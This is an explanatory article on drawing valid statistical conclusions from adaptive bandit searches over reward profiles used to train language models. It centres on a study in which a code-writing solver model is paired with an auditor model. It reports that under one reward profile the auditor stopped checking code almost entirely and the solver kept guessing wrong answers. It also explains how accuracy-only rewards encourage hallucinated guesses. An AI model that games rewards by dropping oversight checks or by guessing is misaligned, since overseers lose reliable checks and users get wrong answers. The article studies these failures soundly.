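# Drawing valid conclusions about reward designs chosen by adaptive bandit search

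## How a bandit algorithm searches over reward profiles

Adaptive reward search chooses the rewards and penalties used to train a language model. The designer writes several candidate sets of rewards, and an algorithm tries them in turn while the model trains, giving more training time to sets that have scored well so far. At the end, the designer has a trained model and a log of scores, and usually wants to conclude from the log that, say, one set of rewards is the best of those tried, or that searching works better than picking one set and staying with it. Such conclusions need more care than those from an ordinary experiment because earlier scores influenced which data the search collected later.

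Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adapt it to its intended uses. This second stage, called post-training, includes methods ranging from instruction tuning to reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. One version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reinforces answers whose rewards exceed the average for the same prompt.

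Small decisions about these numbers can matter a lot. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so training favors the guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing in this way. A designer might respond by giving the model a small reward for abstaining or by penalizing wrong answers. A reward profile is the full list of these values, one for each kind of outcome, and it stays fixed for a period of training.

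It is hard to decide how large the rewards and penalties should be. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes reward design as a process of trial and error that is laborious and error-prone even for experts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which two models learn at once. One writes code, and the other earns rewards for finding bugs in it. A heavier penalty for bugs should make the first model more careful, but the second then has fewer bugs to find and less to gain from looking, so it may stop checking just as the code begins to look safe.

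To settle the amounts, a bandit algorithm tries every candidate profile a little and the promising ones more. This is a compromise between training a model to the end under every profile and cutting every run short. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, object that full training spends as much computing on poor candidates as on good ones. They also warn that performance early in training can mislead, which makes it risky to cut every run short.

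### The bandit loop

The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and must decide, pull after pull, which to play. In the standard version, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, each arm $a$ has a fixed average reward $r(a)$. In every round the algorithm picks one arm $a_t$ and observes a noisy reward for that arm alone. The usual measure of success over $T$ rounds is the regret, the total expected loss compared with playing the best arm $a^*$ throughout:

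$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r(a^*)-r(a_t)\bigr).$$

To keep regret low, an algorithm must balance exploring arms with few pulls against exploiting the arm that looks best. It does not need an accurate estimate for every arm, and it will pull a poor-looking arm only a few more times.

In a reward search each arm is a reward profile. The bandit algorithm acts as the controller of the training run, which proceeds in rounds:

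1. The controller picks a profile on the basis of the scores from earlier rounds.
2. The model trains for a set number of steps under that profile.
3. The evaluation software tests the updated model on tasks held out from training and computes one score.
4. The controller records the score against the profile it picked, and the next round begins.

The score in step 3 is the principal value, the quantity the designer (the "principal") cares about. It has to be separate from the rewards in the profile. If the controller scored profiles by the rewards the model collected under them, a profile could score best merely by assigning higher rewards to the same behavior.

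The textbook assumption that each arm has a fixed average score fails when training continues from round to round, because a profile's score then depends partly on how earlier rounds changed the model.

### Thompson sampling and its relatives

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, balances exploring and exploiting by adding noise to the estimates. In the Gaussian version that Agarwal and colleagues use, the controller keeps for each profile $a$ the number of times it has picked that profile, $n_a$, and the average score that followed, $m_a$. Before each round it makes a draw for every profile by adding random noise to the average:

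$$\text{draw}_a=m_a+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_a+1}}\,z_a.$$

Here $z_a$ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the constant $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The controller picks the profile with the highest draw. The noise shrinks as $n_a$ grows, so the draws for a profile with many uses stay close to its average, while those for a profile with few uses vary widely and sometimes win by luck.

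Suppose there are two profiles and $\sigma=0.55$. The first has averaged 0.25 over 24 uses, so its draws have a standard deviation of $0.55/\sqrt{25}=0.11$. The second has averaged 0.15 over 3 uses, so its draws have a standard deviation of $0.55/\sqrt{4}=0.275$. The second profile therefore has the higher draw about 37% of the time. This is its selection probability, the chance that the controller picks it in this round given the history so far.

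If scores change as the model trains, old scores become a poor guide. Discounted Thompson sampling therefore shrinks the weight of past rounds by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. After each round the controller multiplies every profile's running total of scores and its count of uses by $\gamma$, then adds the new score to the total of the profile just used and 1 to that profile's count. If $y_s$ is the score of round $s$, the count $N_a$ and the total $S_a$ after $t$ rounds are therefore

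$$N_a=\sum_{s\le t:\ a_s=a}\gamma^{\,t-s},\qquad S_a=\sum_{s\le t:\ a_s=a}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,y_s.$$

Both sums run only over the rounds that used profile $a$. In the draws, the discounted average $S_a/N_a$ replaces $m_a$, and $N_a$ replaces $n_a$. When the controller stops choosing a profile, $S_a$ and $N_a$ shrink by the same factor, so the average stays the same while the draws spread more widely around it. Eventually a draw is high enough that the controller chooses the profile again.

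Discounting also keeps the controller's uncertainty about each profile from shrinking to zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, a score from ten rounds ago carries about 35% of the weight of the latest one, and the discounted counts of all profiles sum to at most 10. Even if the controller picked the same profile every round, that profile's draws would still have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus, $\alpha\sqrt{\log(t+1)/n_a}$, to each profile's average score and picks the profile with the highest total. The bonus is larger for profiles that have been used less. Apart from ties, the same history always leads to the same pick. EXP3 was designed for scores that may not follow a stable distribution. It keeps a weight for each profile, makes a fixed share of its picks uniformly at random, and makes the rest at random in proportion to the weights. After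 each pick, it multiplies the chosen profile's weight by a factor that is larger for a higher score and for a less likely pick.

### The design of the Princeton study

Agarwal and colleagues, at Princeton, applied the discounted version to two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model for programming. One copy, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes Python code or abstains. The other, the auditor, receives the problem and the code, and either writes a one-line test that correct code should pass but the solver's code should fail, or abstains. Software then runs the solver's code against the benchmark's tests and the auditor's test, and sorts the result into one of six outcomes.

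| Outcome | What happened | Principal value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The code is correct and the auditor raises no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Caught | The code is wrong and the auditor exposes it | 0.5 |
| Abstain | The solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Truncated | The solver's answer runs out of room before it ends | 0.0 |
| False positive | The code is correct but the auditor flags it | −0.3 |
| Silent failure | The code is wrong and gets past the auditor | −1.0 |

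Agarwal and colleagues say the table reflects a preference for abstaining over a wrong attempt, but this is true only when the error goes undetected, because a caught bug is worth 0.5 and an abstention 0.1. They present the table as one possible way to encode a safety preference, and a different table could rank the same profiles differently.

Each profile contains twelve reward amounts, four for the solver and eight for the auditor. Under the default profile, the solver earns 1.0 for correct code, loses 1.0 for a caught error, and earns 0.1 for either abstaining or making an error nobody catches. The auditor earns 1.0 for a true catch and loses 1.0 for a false alarm. The other seven profiles change some of these amounts. The last two columns below give the probability of being right above which attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than abstaining. These thresholds are calculated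 from the published amounts, and real training only approximates a solver that maximizes its expected reward.

| Profile | Main change from the default | Threshold if the auditor catches every error | Threshold if it catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 55% | 0% |
| Medium abstain | Abstaining earns the solver 0.20 | 60% | 11% |
| High abstain | Abstaining earns the solver 0.55 | 78% | 50% |
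| Strict solver catch | A caught error costs 1.8, an uncaught one 0.2 | 68% | 25% |
| Lenient solver catch | A caught error costs 0.4, an uncaught one earns 0.35 | 36% | 0% |
| Audit seeking | True catches earn the auditor 1.7, false alarms cost 0.55 | 55% | 0% |
| False-positive averse | True catches earn the auditor 0.75, false alarms cost 1.7 | 55% | 0% |
| Silent-failure penalty | An uncaught error costs the solver 0.55, and the auditor pays more for missed bugs | 55% | 42% |

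The default row shows why the auditor matters. With an alert auditor, the solver should abstain on problems it would probably get wrong. Once the auditor stops checking, a wrong answer earns as much as an abstention, so the solver has no reason to abstain, even though the designer values a wrong answer at −1.0.

The search ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 GRPO steps while the auditor stayed frozen. The auditor then trained for 75 steps under the same profile, on fresh code from the updated solver. An evaluation on held-out problems produced the principal value for the controller. Both models carried over into the next round, so only the first round's profile started from the original models. Agarwal and colleagues kept each profile in place for a whole round because a score taken before the models had adapted would be a poor measure of the profile.

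The controller first went through the profiles in a fixed order, then switched to discounted Thompson sampling with $\gamma=0.9$. The paper gives two values for $\sigma$, 0.55 in the list of training settings and 0.65 in the description of the algorithm. Reconstructing the selection probabilities would require knowing which one the software used.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the search with three fixed alternatives. The first trained both models under the default profile throughout. The second, "fixed-binary", also trained both models but used only rewards of 0 and 1. The third trained only the solver, for 150 steps a round so that the number of training steps matched, with a reward of 1 for correct code and 0 for anything else. Each method had one training run. The two fixed runs that trained both models took about 45 GPU-hours of training in total. At that rate, a separate run for each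 of the eight profiles would have taken about 180 GPU-hours.

For the main comparison, the researchers tested saved models from each run on a separate evaluation of 200 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem, instead of reusing the scores that had guided the controller. They then tested the final models on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

### Other searches of this kind

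A small but growing number of studies use designs like Princeton's. In an early example from text generation, *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) used the EXP3 bandit algorithm to choose which quality metric should serve as the next training reward. It updated the bandit with scores on validation data rather than with the reward that trained the model.

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang and colleagues treat each candidate reward function for a simulated robot as a bandit arm. Each arm has its own control policy, so training one policy doesn't change the others.

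Other work uses bandits to choose among reward models, which are models that grade answers. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025; presented at NeurIPS) uses a bandit to pick one reward model for each batch of prompts while a language model trains. The bandit's feedback is the negative of the training loss, which measures how readily the language model learns the grader's preferences and is quite different from a designer's own score. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose a grader for each pair of answers, and initializes the bandit with estimates from existing preference data.

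### Bias, standard error and other basic terms

Every score in such a search is an estimate, and four statistical terms describe how an estimate can go wrong. All four are defined by imagining the same study repeated many times.

Bias is the estimate's average over those repetitions minus the true value. If the estimate averages 0.25 and the true value is 0.20, the bias is +0.05. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next. For an average of $n$ independent scores with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt n$, so 200 independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 give a standard error of about 0.06. More data of the same kind shrinks the standard error but may not reduce the bias.

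Eight answers to one programming problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent, and 1,600 answers to 200 problems give less information than 1,600 answers to different problems. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by treating each problem's answers as a cluster. The standard error also usually depends on whether a repetition means testing the same trained model on new problems or training a new model from scratch.

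A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a stated procedure. A 95% procedure should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and the actual percentage is its coverage. When the estimate is unbiased and roughly normally distributed, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The false-positive rate is the share of repetitions in which a test indicates a difference when none exists. Researchers often set it at 5%. It is unrelated to the auditor's false positives in the Princeton study, which are flags on correct code.

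## Stating which claim the search is meant to support

Bias and coverage both compare an estimate with a true value. After a reward search, "this reward design works" can refer to at least six different true values, and an accurate estimate of one may be a poor estimate of another. The designer therefore has to choose which value to estimate before computing an interval or running a test.

In a search where training continues from round to round, the score after round $t$ can depend on every profile used so far and on their order, so we write it as $Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) uses this notation for experiments that follow a single unit through time, such as a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading jobs to people or to computer algorithms. Such an experiment shows the outcomes for only one sequence of assignments. In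 a search with eight profiles and 80 rounds, that is one of $8^{80}$ possible sequences, or more than $10^{72}$.

Defining the targets takes a few more symbols. $T$ is the last round, and $E$ is an average over fresh training runs. $M_t$ is the model after round $t$ (in the Princeton study, the solver and auditor together), and $q(M)$ is the average score a model $M$ would get on new problems.

| Quantity | Definition | Who needs it | Data that would identify it |
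|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-run value of profile $a$ | $F(a)=E[Y_T(a,a,\dots,a)]$ | A team that will train new models under $a$ from start to finish | Fresh runs that use $a$ throughout |
| One-round gain from $a$ | $E[Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)\mid M_{t-1}]-q(M_{t-1})$ | An engineer with a half-trained model who must choose its next round | Copies of that model, each trained for one round under a different profile |
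| Value of the picked profile | $F(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the profile that comes out on top | A team that will adopt whichever profile wins | Fresh runs under $\hat a$, started after the pick |
| Value of a mixture | $E[Y_T(A_1,\dots,A_T)]$, with each $A_t$ drawn at random using fixed probabilities | A team that wants the variety of a search without running a controller | Fresh runs that draw profiles with those probabilities |
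| Procedure value | The same average, with the controller picking each $A_t$ from earlier scores | Anyone deciding whether to use adaptive search on future models | Several fresh runs of the whole search |
| Checkpoint quality | $q(M_T)$ | Whoever will deploy the model that the search produced | Tests of that model on new problems |

### Claims about a profile

The fixed-run value and the one-round gain call for different experiments. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes BariFit, a trial of text messages for people who had had weight-loss surgery, which needed both kinds. The researchers wanted to know whether an occasional day without a step goal would raise step counts over 120 days, so they assigned each participant to one policy for the whole trial. They also wanted to know whether a reminder to record food worked on the day it arrived, so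 they randomized the reminders every morning.

A log of daily randomizations cannot replace a comparison of whole policies. Statisticians call the effect of one more treatment an excursion effect, because it measures a brief departure from the policy the trial was following. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, point out that this effect depends on the trial's own randomization policy and does not compare always giving a treatment with never giving it. It can show whether giving the treatment more or less often than the trial did would help. Similarly, in a reward search, a large one-round gain in round 60 is a reason to use that profile in round 61, but it is weak evidence for training a new model under that profile from the beginning.

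If the controller picks at random with known probabilities, the search can estimate one-round gains, averaged over the models it happened to pass through. Copying a checkpoint and training each copy under a different profile gives a cleaner estimate for one particular model. Medical researchers cannot copy a patient, so reward searches are easier to study than clinical trials in this respect.

A claim about the value of the picked profile is harder to support because which profile it refers to depends on the data. This value also differs from the value of the best candidate, which may be higher because the search can miss that candidate. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) estimate how much the best policy in a class improves on a baseline, to help decide whether a new policy is worth deploying. This is harder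 than estimating the value of one policy named in advance, especially when several policies tie for best. Near-ties are likely in a reward search whose candidates are all variations on one default. Whitehouse and colleagues apply their method to a trial of job assistance programs in Jordan, where treating one job seeker does not train the next. The method would not by itself solve the problem of a model that keeps its training from round to round.

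### Claims about a mixture, a procedure or a checkpoint

"Mixture" can mean two things. A team might draw one profile at the start of each run and keep it, in which case the expected score is just the weighted average of the fixed-run values. Or it might draw a new profile every round, as in the table. Fixed runs cannot identify the value of that second design, because each model trains under several profiles whose effects may build on or cancel one another. (A single profile made by averaging the reward amounts is another design again, with a fixed-run value of its own.)

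The procedure value concerns the search as a method. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) stress that running the same bandit twice on the same population usually gives different total rewards, and that the expected total depends on the algorithm as well as on the arms. Most methods for adaptively collected data estimate properties of the arms, not this expected total. Their method does address it, but it assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and it averages the rewards over all rounds, whereas a designer who will keep only the final model cares about the last score.

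A procedure value also applies only to one exact procedure. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) notes that the expected reward under a bandit can depend on how many people are in the trial. The value of a reward search can likewise depend on the list of profiles, the starting model, and the number and length of rounds. Agarwal and colleagues varied the number and length of rounds while holding total training roughly constant. Forty rounds of 150 steps per model ended with a higher score than either the standard 80 rounds of 75 or 160 rounds of 38. They ran each schedule once, so the ordering could be luck, but the claim that adaptive search works is still incomplete without a schedule.

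Checkpoint quality is the easiest of the six claims to support, and the only one that a single search can settle. In the Princeton study's held-out evaluation, the final solver from the adaptive run gave wrong code in 28.6% of all its responses, counting abstentions in the total, compared with 59.8% for the solver trained under the default profile throughout. The paper's headline figure, a 52% reduction in hallucinations, comes from this comparison. It is good evidence about two saved solvers on problems of that kind. Concluding that adaptive search halves the hallucination rate in general would require knowing how much the result varies between training runs, and one run per method gives no information about that, however many problems the solvers are tested on.

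### Carry-over

Carry-over is the effect of earlier rounds' profiles on the current round's score. It arises in the Princeton search because both models keep their weights when the profile changes. A profile's average score in the search therefore depends on both the profile and the weights the models happened to have when it was used.

Companies that test software on a whole marketplace have the same difficulty. A ride-sharing platform might alternate between two matching algorithms and compare average performance under each. *Adaptive Experimental Design with Temporal Interference* (Glynn, Johari and Rasouli, 2020) explains that this gives biased estimates because each algorithm starts with drivers and riders in the positions left by the other.

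A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that every round keeps 90% of the previous score and then adds 0.03 under profile A or subtracts 0.02 under profile B. A model trained only under A settles at a score of $0.03/0.1=0.30$, and a model trained only under B settles at −0.20. Now suppose a long search draws A at random in 90% of rounds and B in the other 10%. The overall average is 0.25, and the averages by profile are

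$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0.25+0.03=0.255,\qquad \text{B: } 0.9\times0.25-0.02=0.205.$$

Inside the search, B's average is clearly positive and nearly as high as A's, because B almost always starts from a model that A has trained. The two averages differ by only 0.05, while the true gap between the fixed-run values is 0.50. Running the search for longer would make both averages more precise without moving them toward the fixed-run values. The search still ranks the two profiles correctly in this example, but it may not in real training, where a profile may do well only after another has prepared the model for it.

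The Princeton study gives a rough indication of how much a model's history matters. Agarwal and colleagues took eight solvers and eight auditors saved at different points in the adaptive run and tested all 64 pairings. Averaged over the auditors, the score rose from 0.049 with the earliest solver to 0.242 with the last, while the controller's final estimates for the eight profiles differed by only 0.017 from highest to lowest. These figures come from different evaluations, and some of the rise may be drift, the change that would have occurred under any profile. Still, the comparison suggests that a profile's score in a given round depended much more on how far the solver had progressed than on which profile was used.

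Agarwal and colleagues say they discount old scores because training is "path-dependent." Discounting helps with drift, but it cannot remove carry-over, because even a profile's newest score comes from models trained partly with other profiles.

Low regret is no protection either. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that the usual definition of regret compares the algorithm's losses with those it would have had by switching arms in each round, with its earlier choices left unchanged. They propose "policy regret", which compares the algorithm with one that played a single arm from the start. If the first choice alone determines every later loss, no later switch changes anything, so the usual regret is zero, yet a different first choice might have avoided all the losses. Arora and colleagues use this example to prove that no bandit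 algorithm can guarantee low policy regret when past choices can matter indefinitely.

If past choices matter for only a limited number of rounds, one remedy is to hold each arm for a block longer than that limit. If the limit is unknown, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) offers a way to estimate it from data. But a language model's weights do not return to their starting point when the rewards change, so a reward search may have no useful limit to estimate. The robot-control search by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by training a separate policy for each arm, which takes more computing per arm.

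### The default profile inside and outside the search

At the end of the adaptive run, the controller's discounted average for the default profile was 0.271, third of eight and within 0.0063 of the top. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a fresh solver and auditor under the default profile alone. After round 46, that pair scored −0.166 on the validation problems, and the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. The pair's validation score was negative at all 80 checkpoints, whereas a solver that always returned an empty answer would have scored 0. On LiveCodeBench, the final pair scored −0.7475.

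The solver was not the main problem. If it almost never abstained and the auditor caught almost no errors, a score of −0.166 means that about 42% of its answers were right and 58% were wrong. The same answers would have scored about 0.71 with an auditor that caught every error and raised no false alarms.

The auditor's rewards explain why it stopped checking. Under the default profile, an auditor that abstains earns 0.05 when the code is correct and loses nothing when the code is wrong. An auditor that writes a test earns 1.0 if the test exposes a bug, but loses 0.15 if it misses one, 1.0 if it raises a false alarm and 2.0 if it is invalid. Agarwal and colleagues argue that checking was no longer worthwhile once correct solutions became common.

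That is probably only part of the explanation, since well over half the solver's answers to the validation problems were still wrong, though correct answers may have been more common on the training problems. Abstaining can earn more reward than writing tests even when bugs are plentiful, if the auditor is not good at finding them. Suppose, for example, that the code is wrong 58% of the time, 5% of the auditor's tests are invalid, and its valid tests raise a false alarm on 10% of correct programs. Writing tests then earns more than abstaining only if valid tests catch at least 38% of the bugs.

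Once the auditor has stopped checking, training is unlikely to make it start again. GRPO compares eight auditor responses to the same code, and when all eight abstain they get the same reward, so there is no difference to reinforce. At an abstention rate of 99.7%, about 98% of groups would consist entirely of abstentions if the responses were independent. Without the auditor's checks, the solver has no incentive to abstain, so it keeps guessing.

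In the adaptive run, the auditor never spent long under the default profile before the search switched to another. Two of the other profiles, audit seeking and silent-failure penalty, penalize the auditor for abstaining on wrong code, and rounds under them could have restored its checking before the default's next turn. The default would then have been scored while the auditor was still checking code, much as profile B is in the calculation above. This explanation fits both runs, but it is an inference. Tracking the auditor's abstention rate through the default rounds of the search would test it.

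The difference between the two scores, 0.44, can't be treated as the effect of carry-over, because the scores measure different things. The 0.271 is a weighted average over several rounds from the evaluator that guided the controller, while the −0.166 is one checkpoint's score on a separate evaluator. Testing the saved models from both runs on the same problems would give a fair comparison. The difference in sign is better supported, because Agarwal and colleagues tested checkpoints from both runs on the separate evaluator. The adaptive run rose to a stable positive score there, while the fixed run never got above zero.

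Agarwal and colleagues take the default's high rank in the search as support for calling it a "strong static baseline", which adaptive selection nevertheless beat. The default was a reasonable profile to try, since the other seven are modifications of it. But its rank cannot show that it is strong when used alone, because its estimate comes from rounds that began with models trained largely under other profiles. All eight estimates also lie within 0.017 of one another, so the rank means little. More direct evidence comes from the two fixed designs used to train both models, where the default did worse than the simple rewards of 0 and 1.

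The study therefore shows that the adaptive run produced a better pair of models than one run under the default profile. It does not show whether using another profile throughout would have matched the search. The silent-failure penalty is an obvious candidate because it penalizes the auditor for abstaining on wrong code.

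## Why averages from an adaptive search are biased

The averages in the log would be biased even if there were no carry-over and each round gave an independent measurement of a profile's one true mean score. This is because earlier scores determine how many measurements each profile gets. A profile whose first scores are low by chance gets fewer later measurements to correct its average.

The average for a profile named before the search tends to be too low, while the average for the profile that ranks first at the end is usually too high. Both errors appear in an example small enough to solve exactly.

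### Two arms and three pulls

Suppose an algorithm chooses between two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It pulls each arm once, getting $X_1$ and $X_2$, and then pulls the higher-scoring arm again, getting $Z$. Since both true means are 0, an arm's average reward is biased if its expected value is not 0.

The higher of two independent standard normal draws averages $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$, and the lower averages −0.564. In half of all repetitions, arm 1 has the higher first draw and gets a second pull. The second draw averages 0, so it halves the arm's expected average. In the other half, arm 1 gets no second pull, so its expected average stays at −0.564.

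| Arm 1's first pull | Expected first score | Total pulls | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than arm 2's | +0.564 | 2 | +0.282 |
| Lower than arm 2's | −0.564 | 1 | −0.564 |

The two cases are equally likely, so arm 1's final average has expectation

$$E[\bar X_1]=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi}-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}=-\frac{1}{4\sqrt\pi}\approx-0.14,$$

and by symmetry the same holds for arm 2.

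Now consider the higher of the two final averages. Call the higher first score $M$ and the lower one $m$. The final averages are $A=(M+Z)/2$ and $B=m$, and the larger of them equals $\frac12(A+B)+\frac12|A-B|$. The first term has expectation $-1/(4\sqrt\pi)$, since each arm contributes the bias just found. For the second term, write the difference as

$$A-B=\tfrac34(M-m)-\tfrac14(M+m)+\tfrac12 Z.$$

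Here $M-m=|X_1-X_2|$ and $M+m=X_1+X_2$, and the three parts are independent. The last two parts are symmetric around zero, so dropping the absolute value from $|X_1-X_2|$ leaves the distribution of $|A-B|$ unchanged. It is therefore the absolute value of a normal variable with variance $\frac{9}{16}\cdot2+\frac1{16}\cdot2+\frac14=1.5$, which has expectation $\sqrt{3/\pi}\approx0.98$. Hence

$$E[\max(A,B)]=-\frac{1}{4\sqrt\pi}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac3\pi}\approx+0.35.$$

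The average of an arm named in advance is biased downward because the extra pull dilutes good luck but leaves bad luck unchanged. The average of the top arm is biased upward because which arm finishes on top varies between repetitions and depends partly on luck. The higher final average has expectation +0.35 and the lower has expectation −0.63. Arm 1 finishes on top half the time and at the bottom half the time, so its expected average is the mean of those two values, −0.14. The expected gap between the higher and lower averages is 0.98, even though the arms are identical.

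Adaptive sampling is not needed for the upward bias. If the algorithm pulled both arms twice whatever their scores, each arm's average would be unbiased, but the higher of the two would still have an expectation of +0.40. (Correcting for having picked the maximum is a separate step, with its own methods.)

The downward bias does come from adaptive sampling. Pool all of arm 1's pulls over many repetitions, and their average tends to 0. The average of the per-repetition averages is lower because it counts a lucky repetition with two pulls no more than an unlucky one with a single pull. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for this. If $N$ is the number of times the algorithm pulls an arm and $\bar X$ is that arm's final average,

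$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X,N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the example, the covariance is $3/(8\sqrt\pi)\approx0.21$ and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, which again gives a bias of −0.14. The formula also shows that the bias in a real search is large when the number of pulls depends strongly on luck.

More data does not necessarily reduce the bias relative to the estimate's standard deviation. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulate two identical arms over a million pulls. They split the first half of the pulls evenly at random, then give 90% of the second half to whichever arm is ahead. The first arm's average is still biased downward. Applying the calculation above to their design gives a bias of about $-0.27/\sqrt T$ after $T$ pulls, or 18% of the standard deviation. Both shrink at the same rate,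 so this percentage is the same at a thousand pulls as at a million.

### When the sign is known

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove the general theorem on the downward bias in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Every arm's expected average is at or below its true mean when the algorithm meets two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the algorithm would pick an arm with a certain average, it would also pick that arm with a higher average, all else equal. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that an arm the algorithm does not pick has no influence on which of the others it picks. With only two arms, Exploit is enough. The bias is zero only if an arm's number of pulls does not depend on its own rewards. Greedy selection and common UCB algorithms meet both conditions, and the result extends to standard Thompson sampling.

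The bias can differ between arms, so it can also put them in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues work out a three-pull example in which rewards are 0 or 1 and ties go to the first arm. If the success rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the biases are

$$-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2\quad\text{and}\quad-\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

With true rates of 0.81 and 0.80, these formulas give expected averages of about 0.75 and 0.78. The better arm has the lower expected average because the tie rule makes its number of pulls depend more on its own failures.

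Their theorem applies when the arm and the stopping time are both fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues call the paper's title misleading for practitioners, who often look only at the arm that did best. They separate three ways the data can influence an average and prove whether each, acting alone, biases it upward or downward.

| What depends on the scores | Condition | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|
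| Which arm to pull | A higher reward from an arm never leads to fewer pulls of it | Zero or negative |
| When to stop | A higher reward from the arm never delays the stop | Zero or positive |
| Which arm to report | A higher reward from an arm never makes the algorithm less likely to report it | Zero or positive |

The results require each arm to have a finite mean and at least one pull, plus a technical limit on the expected number of pulls. The paper's example for stopping is a search that alternates between two arms, with rewards of 0 or 1, until the first arm produces a 1. If that arm's true success rate is 0.5, its expected average when the search stops is 0.69. A designer who ends a reward search as soon as the score looks good enough introduces the same kind of bias, but a fixed limit such as Princeton's 80 rounds does not.

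When several of these influences act together, the net bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues show that for lil'UCB, a best-arm search algorithm with its own stopping rule, the average of the reported arm is always biased upward, for any number of arms and any reward distributions with finite means. They leave open whether the same holds for other best-arm algorithms, so upward bias can't be assumed for every combination of controller and stopping rule.

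*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) studies the bias given an outcome, such as an arm winning. For lil'UCB, and for sequential halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the arms, an arm's average is biased upward in the repetitions where it wins and downward in those where it loses. Under sequential halving, the bias over all repetitions is also negative. The +0.35 and −0.63 in the two-arm example follow this pattern. In a reward search, this would mean that a rejected profile is probably somewhat better than its average suggests, and that the winner's lead in the log is too large.

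### How large the bias is

The bias tends to be largest in short experiments. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with two arms that had means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29 after eight pulls, depending on the algorithm. Greedy selection still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 pulls, because it can permanently stop pulling an arm after low early rewards.

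Until recently there was no precise formula for how the bias shrinks in long runs of standard algorithms. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive one for UCB-type rules in which an arm's index, its average plus its bonus, is $\bar x+f_t/\sqrt n$ after $n$ pulls. In the standard version, UCB1, $f_t=\sqrt{2\log t}$. For an arm with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias after a long run of $T$ pulls is approximately

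$$-\frac{2c\,\sigma^2}{f_T\sqrt n}.$$

The constant $c$ is 1 for an arm clearly worse than the best and $1-1/m$ for each of $m$ arms tied for best. For a single best arm, $c$ is 0, which means its bias is too small for this formula to capture.

This result depends on what Wang and colleagues call the effective exploration rate, which is $f_T$ for these rules. If luck raises an arm's average by $1/\sqrt n$, the arm's index becomes too high, and the algorithm keeps pulling it until the shrinking bonus brings the index back down. The number of extra pulls this takes is about $2/f_T$ times the number the arm already has. For UCB1 at $T=1{,}000$, $f_T$ is about 3.7, so the arm would get roughly 54% more pulls if the total were not fixed. A larger bonus makes the allocation less sensitive to luck, which reduces the covariance in the earlier formula and therefore the bias.

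For UCB1 the three cases look like this, leaving out constant factors:

| Arm | Number of pulls $n$ | Size of the bias | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied for best | A fixed share of $T$ | $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ | $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Clearly worse | Of order $\log T$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Single best | Nearly all of $T$ | Smaller than $1/n$ | Close to zero |

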